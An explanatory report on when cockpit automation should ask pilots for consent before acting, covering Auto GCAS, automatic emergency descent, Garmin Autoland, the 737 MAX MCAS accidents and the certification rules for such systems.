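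One controller wanted to take every incoming aircraft under direct control. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would use far more airspace than necessary. If they controlled only the leading aircraft, the ones behind could still do something unexpected. A general warning would be of little use unless they knew where the silent aircraft was going. The group could not agree on an option, and one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all.

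Dekker and Woods concluded that a person who intervenes early has little evidence to justify the disruption, while one who waits for evidence may have no time left to solve the problem. They argued that an alarm would not resolve this, because engineers would have to choose its threshold, and it would typically sound too early or too late. Experience may not help much either. After a close call, controllers are likely to intervene earlier, but then they cannot learn whether the trouble would have cleared up without them.

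The study had six participants, who worked from still pictures with no time limit and under rules that did not yet exist. It explains the dilemma well but cannot show how often controllers would get the timing wrong. Pilots also differ from these controllers because they supervise one aircraft and can feel it move. The dilemma still seems relevant to an automatic recovery in a fighter, where a pilot who cancels early may stop a correct manoeuvre, but one who waits to be sure may have to take over close to the ground.

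*Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design* (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cranfield University experiment with an assistant that could complete the checklist for an overheating engine after one of the two pilots had become incapacitated. In a simulator based on the Airbus A330, the assistant displayed each step with a countdown of five to ten seconds, then carried out the step unless the remaining pilot stopped it. Four professional pilots tried it in two groups, one flying six scenarios and the other eight.

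The pilots thought the assistant should handle checklist actions and leave the larger decisions to them. They considered turning off an engine's master switch too significant for the assistant to do alone. They also disliked its spoken commentary, mainly because it could mask other important sounds and delay urgent tasks. If an assistant acts at the end of a countdown unless the pilot refuses, a pilot who cannot hear what is about to happen, or is too busy to look, has no real chance to refuse.

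The study included only four pilots, who had also helped define the assistant's tasks, so it is best read as early design work. It was about what information pilots need from such an assistant, and it did not measure how many wrong steps they would stop before the timer ran out.

### When asking is worth the cost

Whether a system should ask depends on how often its advice is wrong, how well pilots can tell, and what each kind of mistake costs. Asking before an action pays when:

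*w* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *w*) × *r* × *R* + *D*

Here *w* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *c* is the chance that the pilot catches wrong advice, and *H* is the harm avoided by catching it. The chance that the pilot refuses correct advice is *r*, the harm that refusal causes is *R*, and the average harm from the delay is *D*.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose a system's advice to shut down an engine is wrong 5 percent of the time, and pilots reject 40 percent of the wrong proposals and 5 percent of the right ones. Shutting down a good engine causes 100 units of harm, leaving a failing one running causes 20, and waiting for the pilot's answer causes 0.5 on average.

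- **Benefit of asking:** 0.05 × 0.40 × 100 = 2.00
- **Cost of asking:** 0.95 × 0.05 × 20 + 0.5 = 1.45

Asking is worthwhile here, but only just. Pilots would have to catch at least 29 percent of the wrong proposals for the two sides to balance. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change from the starting case | Benefit | Cost | Better to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.45 | Yes |
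| Time pressure cuts the catch rate to 20% | 1.00 | 1.45 | No |
| Past false alarms raise refusals of right advice to 15% | 2.00 | 3.35 | No |
| Advice is wrong only 1% of the time | 0.40 | 1.49 | No |
| A wrong shutdown is three times as harmful | 6.00 | 1.45 | Yes |

Consent is hardest to justify in the case with more reliable advice. If the advice is wrong only 1 percent of the time, even a pilot who caught every error would add a benefit of only 1.00, which is less than the burden of asking. The last row shows why consent may still be right for a reliable system if its rare mistakes would be disastrous. In practice, designers seldom know the error rate accurately, particularly for situations that the rule writers did not anticipate.

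The calculation compares asking for consent with a system that acts and cannot be stopped. Under management by exception, the pilot might stop some wrong actions anyway, so the benefit of asking should include only the additional errors it catches. If a pilot would have vetoed 25 percent of the wrong shutdowns, asking raises the catch rate by 15 percentage points and the benefit falls to 0.75. The harm from asking would fall too, because the pilot would also have vetoed some sound shutdowns.

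The formula also leaves out how requests for consent affect the pilot's attention over a whole flight. Billings favoured consent partly because it keeps pilots involved, which would be an extra benefit. But frequent requests could have the opposite effect if pilots learned to approve them by habit.

Experiments give only rough values for these terms. In the San Antonio case, six of the ten pilots who received the poor suggestion rejected it, a catch rate of 60 percent. But these pilots were at a desk and could compare several routes without also having to fly an aircraft. There is little reason to expect the same rate from a pilot who has ten seconds to decide about an engine.

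### Remedies that researchers have tested

Airlines already use a second person as a safeguard when a pilot is about to cut off fuel to an engine. However, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow its directives when other information contradicted them. Both crew members may have been relying on the same aid rather than checking independently.

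In the same experiment, training that focused on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. In another pair of experiments, with students and with professional pilots, such training reduced omission errors among the students, but the bias persisted in crews despite display changes and explicit instructions to verify. It is therefore unclear which kind of error training reduces. Reducing commission errors would matter more for consent, because approving a bad proposal is a commission error.

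Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In an analysis done after the experiment, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information and less likely to make errors. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so an airline would not necessarily produce the same behaviour by telling crews that they are responsible, as the regulations already do.

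The most promising result comes from changing what the aid displays. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) noted that people usually know only an aid's overall reliability, which does not help them decide whether to trust it this time. If an aid is right 70 percent of the time, its advice might be almost certainly right in one case and close to a guess in the next. McGuirl and Sarter tested an icing aid based on a neural network, a program that learns from examples, with 30 instructor pilots who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other 15 also saw a continually updated measure of its confidence.

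Pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. Reversing a response is a different safeguard from refusing bad advice at the outset, and it works only if the action can be undone and the aircraft is high enough for a second attempt.

A confidence display also depends on whether the aid can detect when it is likely to be wrong. If a faulty sensor gives a plausible reading, a rule-based system could report high confidence in a false diagnosis, and a pilot who had learned to trust the confidence figure would be more likely to approve it.

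## Systems that act without asking first

Designers have dropped prior consent mainly when asking would take longer than the emergency allows, or when the pilot may be unable to answer. Both problems can arise when a fighter is diving at a hillside, because the pilot may have blacked out with a few seconds left. If the pilot of a light aircraft is unconscious, there may be plenty of time but nobody to ask. Equipment built for these emergencies acts without asking first, and the pilot can stop it if able.

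Many functions that act without asking still depend on an earlier choice by the crew. In 91 percent of the cases Airbus analysed on its A350s and A380s, crews let the autopilot fly the collision advisory, and they had engaged that autopilot themselves. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX made no such choice about one of its functions, because they had never been told about it.

### Why warnings did not stop fighters hitting the ground

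In controlled flight into terrain, a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (2012), Griffin, Turner and colleagues called it the leading cause of death among US Air Force fighter pilots and blamed it for a quarter of the fighters destroyed over the previous 40 years. The Air Force had fitted the F-16 with several warning systems, but a warning has to sound early enough for the pilot to react, so such systems are prone to nuisance alerts.

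A rough calculation shows how much earlier a warning must come than an automatic pull-up. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 450 knots with its wings level. Leveling off with a 5 g pull-up, at five times the normal force of gravity, takes about 590 feet of height. The aircraft loses another 380 feet every second until the pull-up begins. If the pilot needs two seconds to react, the warning must sound at about 1,350 feet, whereas an automatic pull-up could wait until about 590 feet. Both figures need an added safety margin.

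A pilot practising ground attack may often dive between those two heights on purpose, and would hear a warning each time. Griffin and colleagues reported that pilots learned to ignore such warnings. Pilots also missed them when they were overloaded, fixated on something else, disoriented or unconscious. More training did not prevent the accidents, and experience made no difference to the accident rate.

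### How Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered the Air Force's F-16 fleet in September 2014. Griffin and colleagues describe a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

1. The software places the aircraft's position on a stored map of terrain heights.
2. It scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead. In a turn, the fan bends into the turn. In a steep dive it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could pull out in any direction.
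3. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a simple side view of the ground.
4. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright now and pulled up at 5 g, and keeps updating this prediction.
5. If any part of that path touches the terrain profile, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up.
6. When the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system ends the manoeuvre, notifies the pilot and returns control.

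The system acts late because its fourth step tests the escape path instead of the path the aircraft is on. It does nothing while an escape is still comfortably possible. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), designers set the system to activate later than a human pilot would manoeuvre.

Waiting this long partly substitutes for asking the pilot. A pilot who was aware of the ground would almost certainly have pulled up already, so inaction is good evidence, though not proof, that something is wrong. An F-16 can pull more than 5 g, so a pilot could in principle start the recovery later and survive, and Auto GCAS would interrupt that pilot.

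The first version, in the mid-1980s, used a radar altimeter that measured only the height above the ground directly below, so it could not detect a hill ahead. Engineers added the terrain map in 1992, but the hardware the system needed was too expensive for the wider fleet until the Air Force upgraded its F-16s for other reasons between 2000 and 2005.

### Preventing collisions comes third

Engineers ranked three general requirements and derived every detailed requirement from them. If two conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority. The examples below come mostly from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

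| Rank | Requirement | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | The pilot can interrupt a recovery. No recovery starts during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at a very steep angle to the airflow, or after a failure in equipment the system depends on. |
| 2 | Do not interfere | No recovery starts during a landing. The pilot can switch the system off or choose the level of protection. |
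| 3 | Prevent collisions | The aircraft recovers before it reaches the ground. |

Putting the system's purpose last prevents some dangerous recoveries. If a faulty sensor indicated that an upside-down aircraft was upright, pulling up would drive it towards the ground. According to FAA VAIL project material on the design, the system switches itself off if it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude. The designers accepted that some pilots would therefore lose their protection at a bad moment.

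The second requirement gives pilots some say in advance. A pilot who leaves the system on gives a weak form of standing consent to its recoveries, which it performs without asking.

### How a pilot overrides it

In extensive testing, the engineers learned that too much freedom to override could make the recovery fail. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer quoted by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, said that even a slight stick movement in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum height. In hard pull-ups, a 0.3-second override lost the aircraft hundreds of feet.

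The team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder, within limits, and can cancel the manoeuvre by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. This prevents an accidental nudge from cancelling the recovery, but a disoriented pilot can still wrongly choose to cancel it.

PACT, the British scheme of agreed automation levels, would have raised its support in steps as a pilot became disoriented. Auto GCAS responds only to the aircraft's path, so it avoids the errors that estimating the pilot's condition would introduce.

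### The record, and what pilots made of it

By the autumn of 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. That record is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560 recoveries, and test crews choose the conditions they fly in.

One of the best-known recoveries in service came in May 2016, when a pilot with the call sign Ocho, assigned to an Arizona Air National Guard squadron, lost consciousness in an F-16 and the system pulled the aircraft up. He later visited the test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The squadron's meeting room is named after one of its pilots, who died in 2001 in an F-16 without the system.

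By then, the software was on more than 600 F-16s, and Air Combat Command had counted four saves. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. According to the page, the system can prevent 98 percent of the F-16's controlled flights into terrain and was extended to the F-35 in 2019.

These are the developer's own figures. The system acts so late that most of those aircraft would probably have crashed without it. But a count of saves leaves out any crash that happened with the system off, inhibited or too slow, so it cannot show how often Auto GCAS fails when a pilot needs it. In 2012, about 1,400 older F-16s worldwide still had no protection at all because their analogue flight control computers could not run the software.

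Pilots resisted the idea at first. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes Skoog as saying their opinion reversed completely within weeks of the system's arrival. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who included Skoog, studied why test pilots came to trust it. Trust depended on having no nuisance activations, on recoveries that resembled what a pilot would have done, and on training that let pilots verify the system's reliability. Test pilots see far more of a system's workings than most pilots do, so squadron pilots may have trusted it for other reasons, such as hearing that it had saved a colleague.

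A light aircraft may be unable to fly a recovery that feels natural in a fighter. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) point out in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* that civil autopilots generally command less than 2 g. At the speed and dive angle in the earlier example, a 2 g pull-up would use nearly four times as much height, so the system would have to act much sooner and would interrupt normal flying more often. Letting the software choose among several escape paths, such as a climbing turn away from a ridge, reduces the problem.

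LeClair and colleagues drew on 53 flights with experimental NASA software in a light aircraft. They reported few nuisance activations but found critical deficiencies in the software. They wanted pilots to be able to disconnect it manually and immediately, because a rare false activation could create a hazard where none existed.

### Descending when the cabin loses pressure

In August 2005, an airliner left Larnaca in Cyprus with 121 people on board and failed to pressurise. The crew did not detect the problem and lost consciousness as the aircraft climbed. It flew on under autopilot until the fuel ran out, then crashed near Marathon in Greece. Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9* (2023) cites the accident as a reason for the company's automatic emergency descent.

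At high altitude, a person without oxygen may have 15 seconds or less of useful consciousness. The crew must put on masks, start a descent and tell air traffic control. On the Airbus system, pilots can start the descent themselves by pressing a button and extending the speed brakes. If they do nothing, the descent starts automatically after a countdown, which ends 15 seconds after the alert on the A350-1000 (Airbus, 2018).

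That countdown is a form of management by exception. A descent is a reasonable response whether the crew's silence means agreement, confusion or unconsciousness. The length of the wait is harder to choose. Aviation Week's *Auto Emergency Descents* cites research in which 80 percent of pilots with no experience of rapid decompression took up to 15 seconds to respond correctly. A shorter wait would start the descent before many capable crews had responded, but a longer one would keep the aircraft longer at an altitude where people without masks are losing consciousness.

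Manufacturers have also made different choices about where the aircraft goes. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from the international federation of air traffic controllers, compares them:

| | Dassault Falcon | Airbus A350 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the descent | Cabin altitude reaches 9,700 feet with the autopilot on and the aircraft above 30,000 feet | The crew does not react to a pressurisation alert within 15 seconds |
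| Where the aircraft turns | 90 degrees to the left | About 3 nautical miles to the right of its route, if it was following one; otherwise it keeps its heading |
| Where it levels off | 15,000 feet | 10,000 feet, or higher if terrain requires |

A controller who sees an aircraft leave its altitude unannounced has to move other traffic out of its way without knowing which of these designs is on board. IFATCA supports the systems because they are likely to save lives, but wants them all to behave the same way.

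### Landing for a pilot who cannot

Garmin's Emergency Autoland also picks an airport and lands the aircraft. The loss of a Learjet in 1999 inspired the system, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. The crew stopped answering controllers, the aircraft flew on for nearly four hours, and all six people on board died, including the golfer Payne Stewart.

Anyone on board can start Autoland with a button, and it can also start by itself. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) and FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describe the triggers and the checks that come first:

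| What starts it | What happens before Autoland takes over |
|---|---|
| Someone presses the button | A delay of up to 10 seconds, depending on the aircraft |
| The cabin loses pressure | The autopilot descends, by default to 15,000 feet, and the system then checks for a response |
| The aircraft flies erratically | The autopilot levels the aircraft, and the system checks for a response |
| The pilot touches nothing for a long time | The screen prompts the pilot to press a key |

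The Civil Aviation Authority gives a two-minute delay for automatic activations, during which the pilot can cancel. The *Pilot's Operating Handbook* (2019) for the Daher TBM 940, a single-engined turboprop, gives the same period for the third trigger: Autoland starts once the levelling mode has been on for two minutes. After Autoland takes over, the pilot can still cancel it at any time by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot button on the panel.

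The system then transmits a Mayday call and normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which gives controllers time to move other aircraft. It looks for a suitable airport within 200 nautical miles, flies a satellite-guided approach, lands, brakes to a stop and may shut down the engines.

Autoland cannot detect other aircraft, follow a controller's instructions or abandon a landing if something is on the runway. It may also land against the flow of traffic. IFATCA's paper states that Autoland can comply with TCAS resolution advisories, but both regulators' notices contradict this, and the British one warns that another aircraft's TCAS may have to reverse its own instruction as a result.

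Autoland can start when nobody needs it. In September 2024, an unidentified object struck a Cirrus jet on its approach to Austin, Texas. Autoland activated twice, for ten seconds each time, and the pilot landed the aircraft himself.

### The King Air over Colorado

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the account of the aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation. The cabin rapidly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. The emergency descent and Autoland then engaged automatically. The aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed safely. This was the first time Autoland had been used in a real emergency.

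Autoland reported "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, which the operator called incorrect. The operator's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the pilots chose to leave the system engaged and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. He cited cloud, mountains, icing and the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and pointed to the regulation that gives the pilot in command emergency authority.

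There is independent evidence that at least one pilot was conscious. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot flying nearby, heard someone report lost pressurisation on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. Another pilot in the area recorded a crew member saying they could transmit only on that frequency. The only evidence that the crew deliberately left Autoland on comes from the operator, and the pilots had not spoken publicly by early 2026. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* prints the FAA's statement, which confirms the activation and the lost communication with controllers but does not address the crew's decision.

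The operator's account is plausible. One of the system's broadcasts gave 19 minutes to landing, and a conscious crew could have cancelled Autoland with one button at any point in that time. Autoland treats an unanswered check as a sign of incapacity, but if the operator is right, this crew did not answer because they agreed with what the aircraft was doing.

It is less clear how well informed that agreement was. The supplement to the King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by incapacitation, and The Air Current found that the supplement does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing. Garmin had designed the system to work with nobody at the controls and had spent less time on what a conscious pilot might want. The crew would have had to cancel Autoland altogether to choose their own radio frequency. Townsley described the system as "binary (all-or-nothing)".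 Under PACT, by contrast, a pilot could have handed over the flying and kept the radio.

Reliability is the more serious issue. Garmin's Phil Straub told The Air Current that the company had argued for less redundancy than airliners need for automatic landings, because a flight that has lost its pilots is already likely to end badly. In an example with invented numbers, if Autoland failed in one landing in 100, it would cut the chance of a crash from near certainty to 1 percent for passengers with an unconscious pilot. For a capable crew who would crash once in 10,000 such flights, it would make a crash 100 times as likely. The King Air's crew faced worse conditions than usual, so their choice may still have been sensible, but the system's safety case did not cover it.

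More pilots are likely to face the same choice. By June 2026, more than 2,000 aircraft carried Autoland, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), up from about 800 in mid-2024. Garmin said it was learning from the event.

### MCAS: an automatic action nobody had described

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a function in the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, which made the nose rise too easily when the wings met the air at a steep angle. When a sensor measured such an angle with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail.

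MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the airflow. Each time it activated, it could move the stabiliser for almost ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

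Boeing did not describe MCAS in the flight crew manual. It expected pilots to treat an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault for which they had memorised a procedure. At the end of that procedure, pilots use two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor, then turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee investigated the first accident and published its final report in 2019. A replacement sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. The final report on the second accident came from Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau in 2022. Together they cover three flights on which MCAS responded to a false reading:

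| Flight | What the crew had been told | What they did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 43, 28 October 2018 | Nothing about MCAS | Used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Landed in Jakarta |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Nothing about MCAS, and not that the previous crew had used the cutout switches | Trimmed against it repeatedly, but never used the cutout switches | Crashed into the Java Sea; 189 people died |
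| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions on the symptoms and the cutout switches | Used the switches, could not move the wheel by hand, then restored electric trim | Crashed near Addis Ababa; 157 people died |

The pilots had an override on all three flights, and it worked on the first. That crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, did not know what was moving the stabiliser, but they recognised that something was and used the cutout switches to disconnect it. The captain's maintenance entry left out both the continuous stall warning and the use of the switches, so the next crew did not know about either.

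On Lion Air 610, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. Each correction worked for a few seconds, so the fault may have looked less like a runaway stabiliser, which would normally keep moving. The control column was shaking to warn of a stall, the captain's speed and height readings differed from the first officer's, and the first officer was searching for a checklist on unreliable airspeed. After the captain handed over control, the first officer made shorter corrections, and the nose dropped too far to recover. Pulling back on the column, which stopped nose-down electric trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

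The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, the missing description of MCAS, and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined those assumptions in a 2019 report. When Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, it reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault behind it, so the test pilots had only one symptom to recognise, without the shaking column and the conflicting instruments.

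The Ethiopian Airlines crew knew more about MCAS than the Lion Air crew had. The first officer called for the cutout switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser, and the captain agreed. By then the nose was trimmed well down, the engines were still at take-off thrust and the aircraft was accelerating. The air loads at high speed made the trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew apparently reconnected the electric trim and used it briefly, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

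Investigators disagreed about how much of this the crew could have prevented. The Ethiopian bureau attributed the accident to MCAS and described its activation as unrecoverable. The US board agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures, and that the Ethiopian bureau's report should have given more attention to how the crew managed thrust and speed. Both views can be partly right. Reducing thrust earlier would have made the wheel easier to turn, but the crew had to think of this while dealing with a false stall warning, and pilots learn to keep thrust on in response to a stall warning.

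### What an override needs before it can replace consent

A pilot who is asked for consent learns that the system exists, what it is about to do and that an answer is due. Without a request, the pilot has to learn all of this some other way. The Lion Air 610 pilots had not learned from training or manuals that the system existed, and the cockpit displays did not show what it was about to do. The Ethiopian crew had received a description of the symptoms and identified the right switches, but ran out of time to finish the remedy.

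Auto GCAS meets these conditions better for most pilots. They train with it, the recovery is unmistakable, and they can end it with one switch. Time is still a weakness, because a pilot who suspects a false activation close to the ground has perhaps a second or two to decide. Designers therefore made false activations unlikely, and the system switches itself off when it detects unreliable sensor data. MCAS as Boeing first built it kept acting on one sensor's readings even when the other's differed. Before the aircraft returned to service, regulators required a redesign that made MCAS compare both sensors and act only once for each high-angle event. The certification rules changed afterwards.

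Overrides also leave the aircraft in different conditions. Cancelling Autoland in level flight gives the pilot a stable aircraft, whereas the MCAS cutout switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser further but left it wherever MCAS had put it.

### The case for acting first, and the case against

The best argument for acting first is that the pilot sometimes cannot answer in time. In the diving F-16, waiting two seconds for an answer would use up more height than the recovery itself. An unconscious pilot cannot answer at all, and a system that treats silence as refusal would let the aircraft crash. A second argument comes from Anna Dietrich, a consultant on automation policy, who told The Air Current that fully automating a function is generally safer because it reduces mistakes in the interaction between pilots and machines, such as the confusion over autopilot modes at Strasbourg.

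The drawback of automatic action is that a faulty sensor can move the controls directly. A pilot asked to approve "nose down" during a normal climb would probably refuse, at least the first time. LeClair and colleagues, who favour automatic recovery, accept that every safety system has some chance of causing harm. That chance is easier to justify when the alternative is an almost certain crash. MCAS operated on flights where the aircraft was in no danger until the false reading, so even a rare malfunction could do more harm than MCAS prevented.

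People outside the aircraft bear some of the risk too. When Autoland takes over, controllers have to clear a path for an aircraft that will not follow instructions, and nobody has settled who is responsible for separating it from other traffic. IFATCA reported that controllers in European simulations of airliners with incapacitated crews remained well aware of the situation, but the simulated workload was unrealistically light.

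Pilots may also come to rely on emergency equipment when they could handle the situation themselves. Cirrus aircraft have carried a whole-aircraft parachute since the late 1990s, and some pilots have used it when they might have landed normally. The company credits it with saving 270 lives, so a few unnecessary uses may be acceptable. Pilots could come to rely on Autoland in the same way, but unlike with a parachute, they are expected to supervise it all the way down. The Air Current judged that the King Air's crew would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had gone wrong, even if no one had given them the information they needed to supervise the system.

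## How such systems are approved for flight

Before a new cockpit system can fly on an airliner, its manufacturer must show a regulator how the system could fail, how often, and what the crew would then do. The US requirements for large aeroplanes are in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, and Europe's CS-25 is very similar. Neither has a separate chapter for advisory systems, so a diagnosis program must meet the same general requirements as a fuel pump or an autopilot. Several of those requirements depend on an estimate of how pilots will behave.

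### Matching failures to probabilities

Section 25.1309, which the FAA revised in 2024, requires failures to be rarer the more harm they would do. FAA guidance groups failures into classes by severity and gives approximate limits for each class. For software, manufacturers normally follow DO-178C, an industry standard that uses the same classes to set how rigorously they must develop the program.

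| Worst effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: normally the loss of the aircraft, with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin or increase in workload | 1 in 100,000 | C |
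| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or increase in workload | May be higher than 1 in 100,000 | D |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E |

A single fault, however unlikely, must also never cause a catastrophic failure. The 2024 revision added limits on latent failures, which are faults that stay hidden until something else fails.

For an advisory system, the applicant has to consider false advice separately from missing advice. If a diagnosis program goes blank, the crew can still read the gauges and use a checklist. A program that identifies the wrong engine as faulty could lead the crew of a twin-engined aircraft to shut down the only good one.

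The probability limits suit parts that break at measurable rates, but not software, because a badly written rule gives the same wrong answer every time its conditions arise. Under DO-178C, developers must therefore write requirements, trace each one to the code and to tests, and measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the outcome.

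The limits in the table are quantitative, but a level A certificate records that developers completed certain work. It doesn't measure the chance that the program is wrong. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is therefore only partly right to present this approval process as a model for regulating AI and as proof that quantitative safety thresholds are possible for very complex systems.

### What the crew must be able to see and do

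Under section 25.1322 of Part 25, an alert must give the crew enough information to identify the problem and decide what action to take, if any. Pilots must be able to notice and understand it even when several alerts appear together. The flood of messages on Qantas flight 32 showed how hard this is to achieve. Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, and designers must minimise false and nuisance alerts.

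Section 25.1302 requires that the equipment pilots use from their seats give them the controls and information they need for their tasks. The equipment must also behave predictably and unambiguously, let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task, and help them manage errors that designers can reasonably expect. An associate system that rearranges the map whenever it infers a new task might not easily meet the predictability requirement. Its designers could argue that lit buttons like those in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate make the inference visible, but a regulator would probably want to see pilots cope with a wrong inference.

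Section 25.1329 governs autopilots. Each pilot must be able to disconnect the autopilot quickly from the control wheel or its equivalent. The aircraft must display which mode is active and which modes are armed, and the position of a switch does not count as a display. The autopilot must not create a hazard when a pilot overrides it by pushing or pulling on the controls. At Nagoya in 1994, an A300's autopilot kept trimming the nose up while the pilots pushed forward on the controls.

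None of these sections requires equipment to request consent before it acts. A system that acts without asking can comply, provided the crew can understand what it is doing and intervene in time.

### Why readable rules are hard to verify

Engineers can read and dispute the production rules in a rule-based adviser. Broderick (1997), in *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*, a NASA-supported guide for managers, describes the knowledge in such programs as rules of thumb. These rules can be incomplete or false even if the inference engine, the program that applies them, does so perfectly. The engine is ordinary software that developers can test like any other.

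An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose an engineer writes four rules for advising the crew of a twin-engined aircraft about engine oil:

- **Shutdown rule:** If oil pressure is low and oil temperature is high, recommend shutting down the engine.
- **Sensor rule:** If oil pressure is low and oil temperature is normal, conclude that the pressure sensor has failed.
- **Ignore rule:** If the pressure sensor has failed, disregard it for the rest of the flight.
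- **Last-engine rule:** If the other engine is off, recommend keeping this one running.

Each rule looks sensible. They depend on three yes-or-no facts, so there are eight possible situations, and a reviewer can work out the advice for all of them:

| Oil pressure | Oil temperature | Advice if the other engine is running | Advice if the other engine is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | None | Keep running |
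| Normal | High | None | Keep running |
| Low | Normal | Sensor failed | Sensor failed; keep running |
| Low | High | Shut down | Shut down; keep running |

The second row is missing a rule, so the adviser doesn't warn that the oil is overheating. In the bottom right-hand cell, the rules conflict, and the crew would receive opposite recommendations about their only working engine. The engineer could resolve this by giving the last-engine rule priority. But if a colleague later adds a rule to shut down a burning engine, that priority would make the adviser recommend keeping the last engine running even when it is on fire.

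The table doesn't show a worse problem, which depends on the order of events. If oil leaks slowly, the pressure falls before the remaining oil overheats. The sensor rule fires first and wrongly marks the sensor as faulty, and the ignore rule then discards the pressure reading. When the temperature rises a few minutes later, the shutdown rule can't fire without a pressure reading, so the adviser gives no warning as the engine fails. To find this error, a reviewer has to test sequences of readings as well as single situations.

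Even complete and consistent rules may contain wrong knowledge. For example, an expert who learned on an older engine might set "high" at 150 degrees when the new engine suffers damage at 130. Only data from the new engine, or someone who knows it well, could reveal the mistake. Abbott's test of DRAPhyS on real accidents revealed a similar weakness in the system's turbine blade rule.

These checks quickly get harder as a rule base grows. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine into more than a million situations. The 66 failure bits in Duke and Regenie's flight control system give about 7 × 10¹⁹ combinations, although many of these could never happen. Comparing rules two at a time is much more practical, since 300 rules make only 44,850 pairs. This would catch the direct conflict in the oil example but not the slow leak, which involves three rules and the passage of time.

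DO-178C doesn't remove the difficulty. Tests could exercise every statement in the inference engine with only a few rules loaded. The standard also requires developers to verify data that changes how the software behaves, which would normally include a rule base kept in a separate file, but they verify it against the requirements. If those require the program to ignore a failed sensor for the rest of the flight, a program that does so and misses the leak still meets them.

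### When safety depends on the pilot noticing

An applicant might argue that wrong advice has only a minor effect because the pilot decides whether to follow it. FAA guidance lets applicants count on a crew's response if the crew has the information and time to respond and doesn't need exceptional skill. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA, observed that the current approach to safety relies on automation handing authority to a human when something goes wrong.

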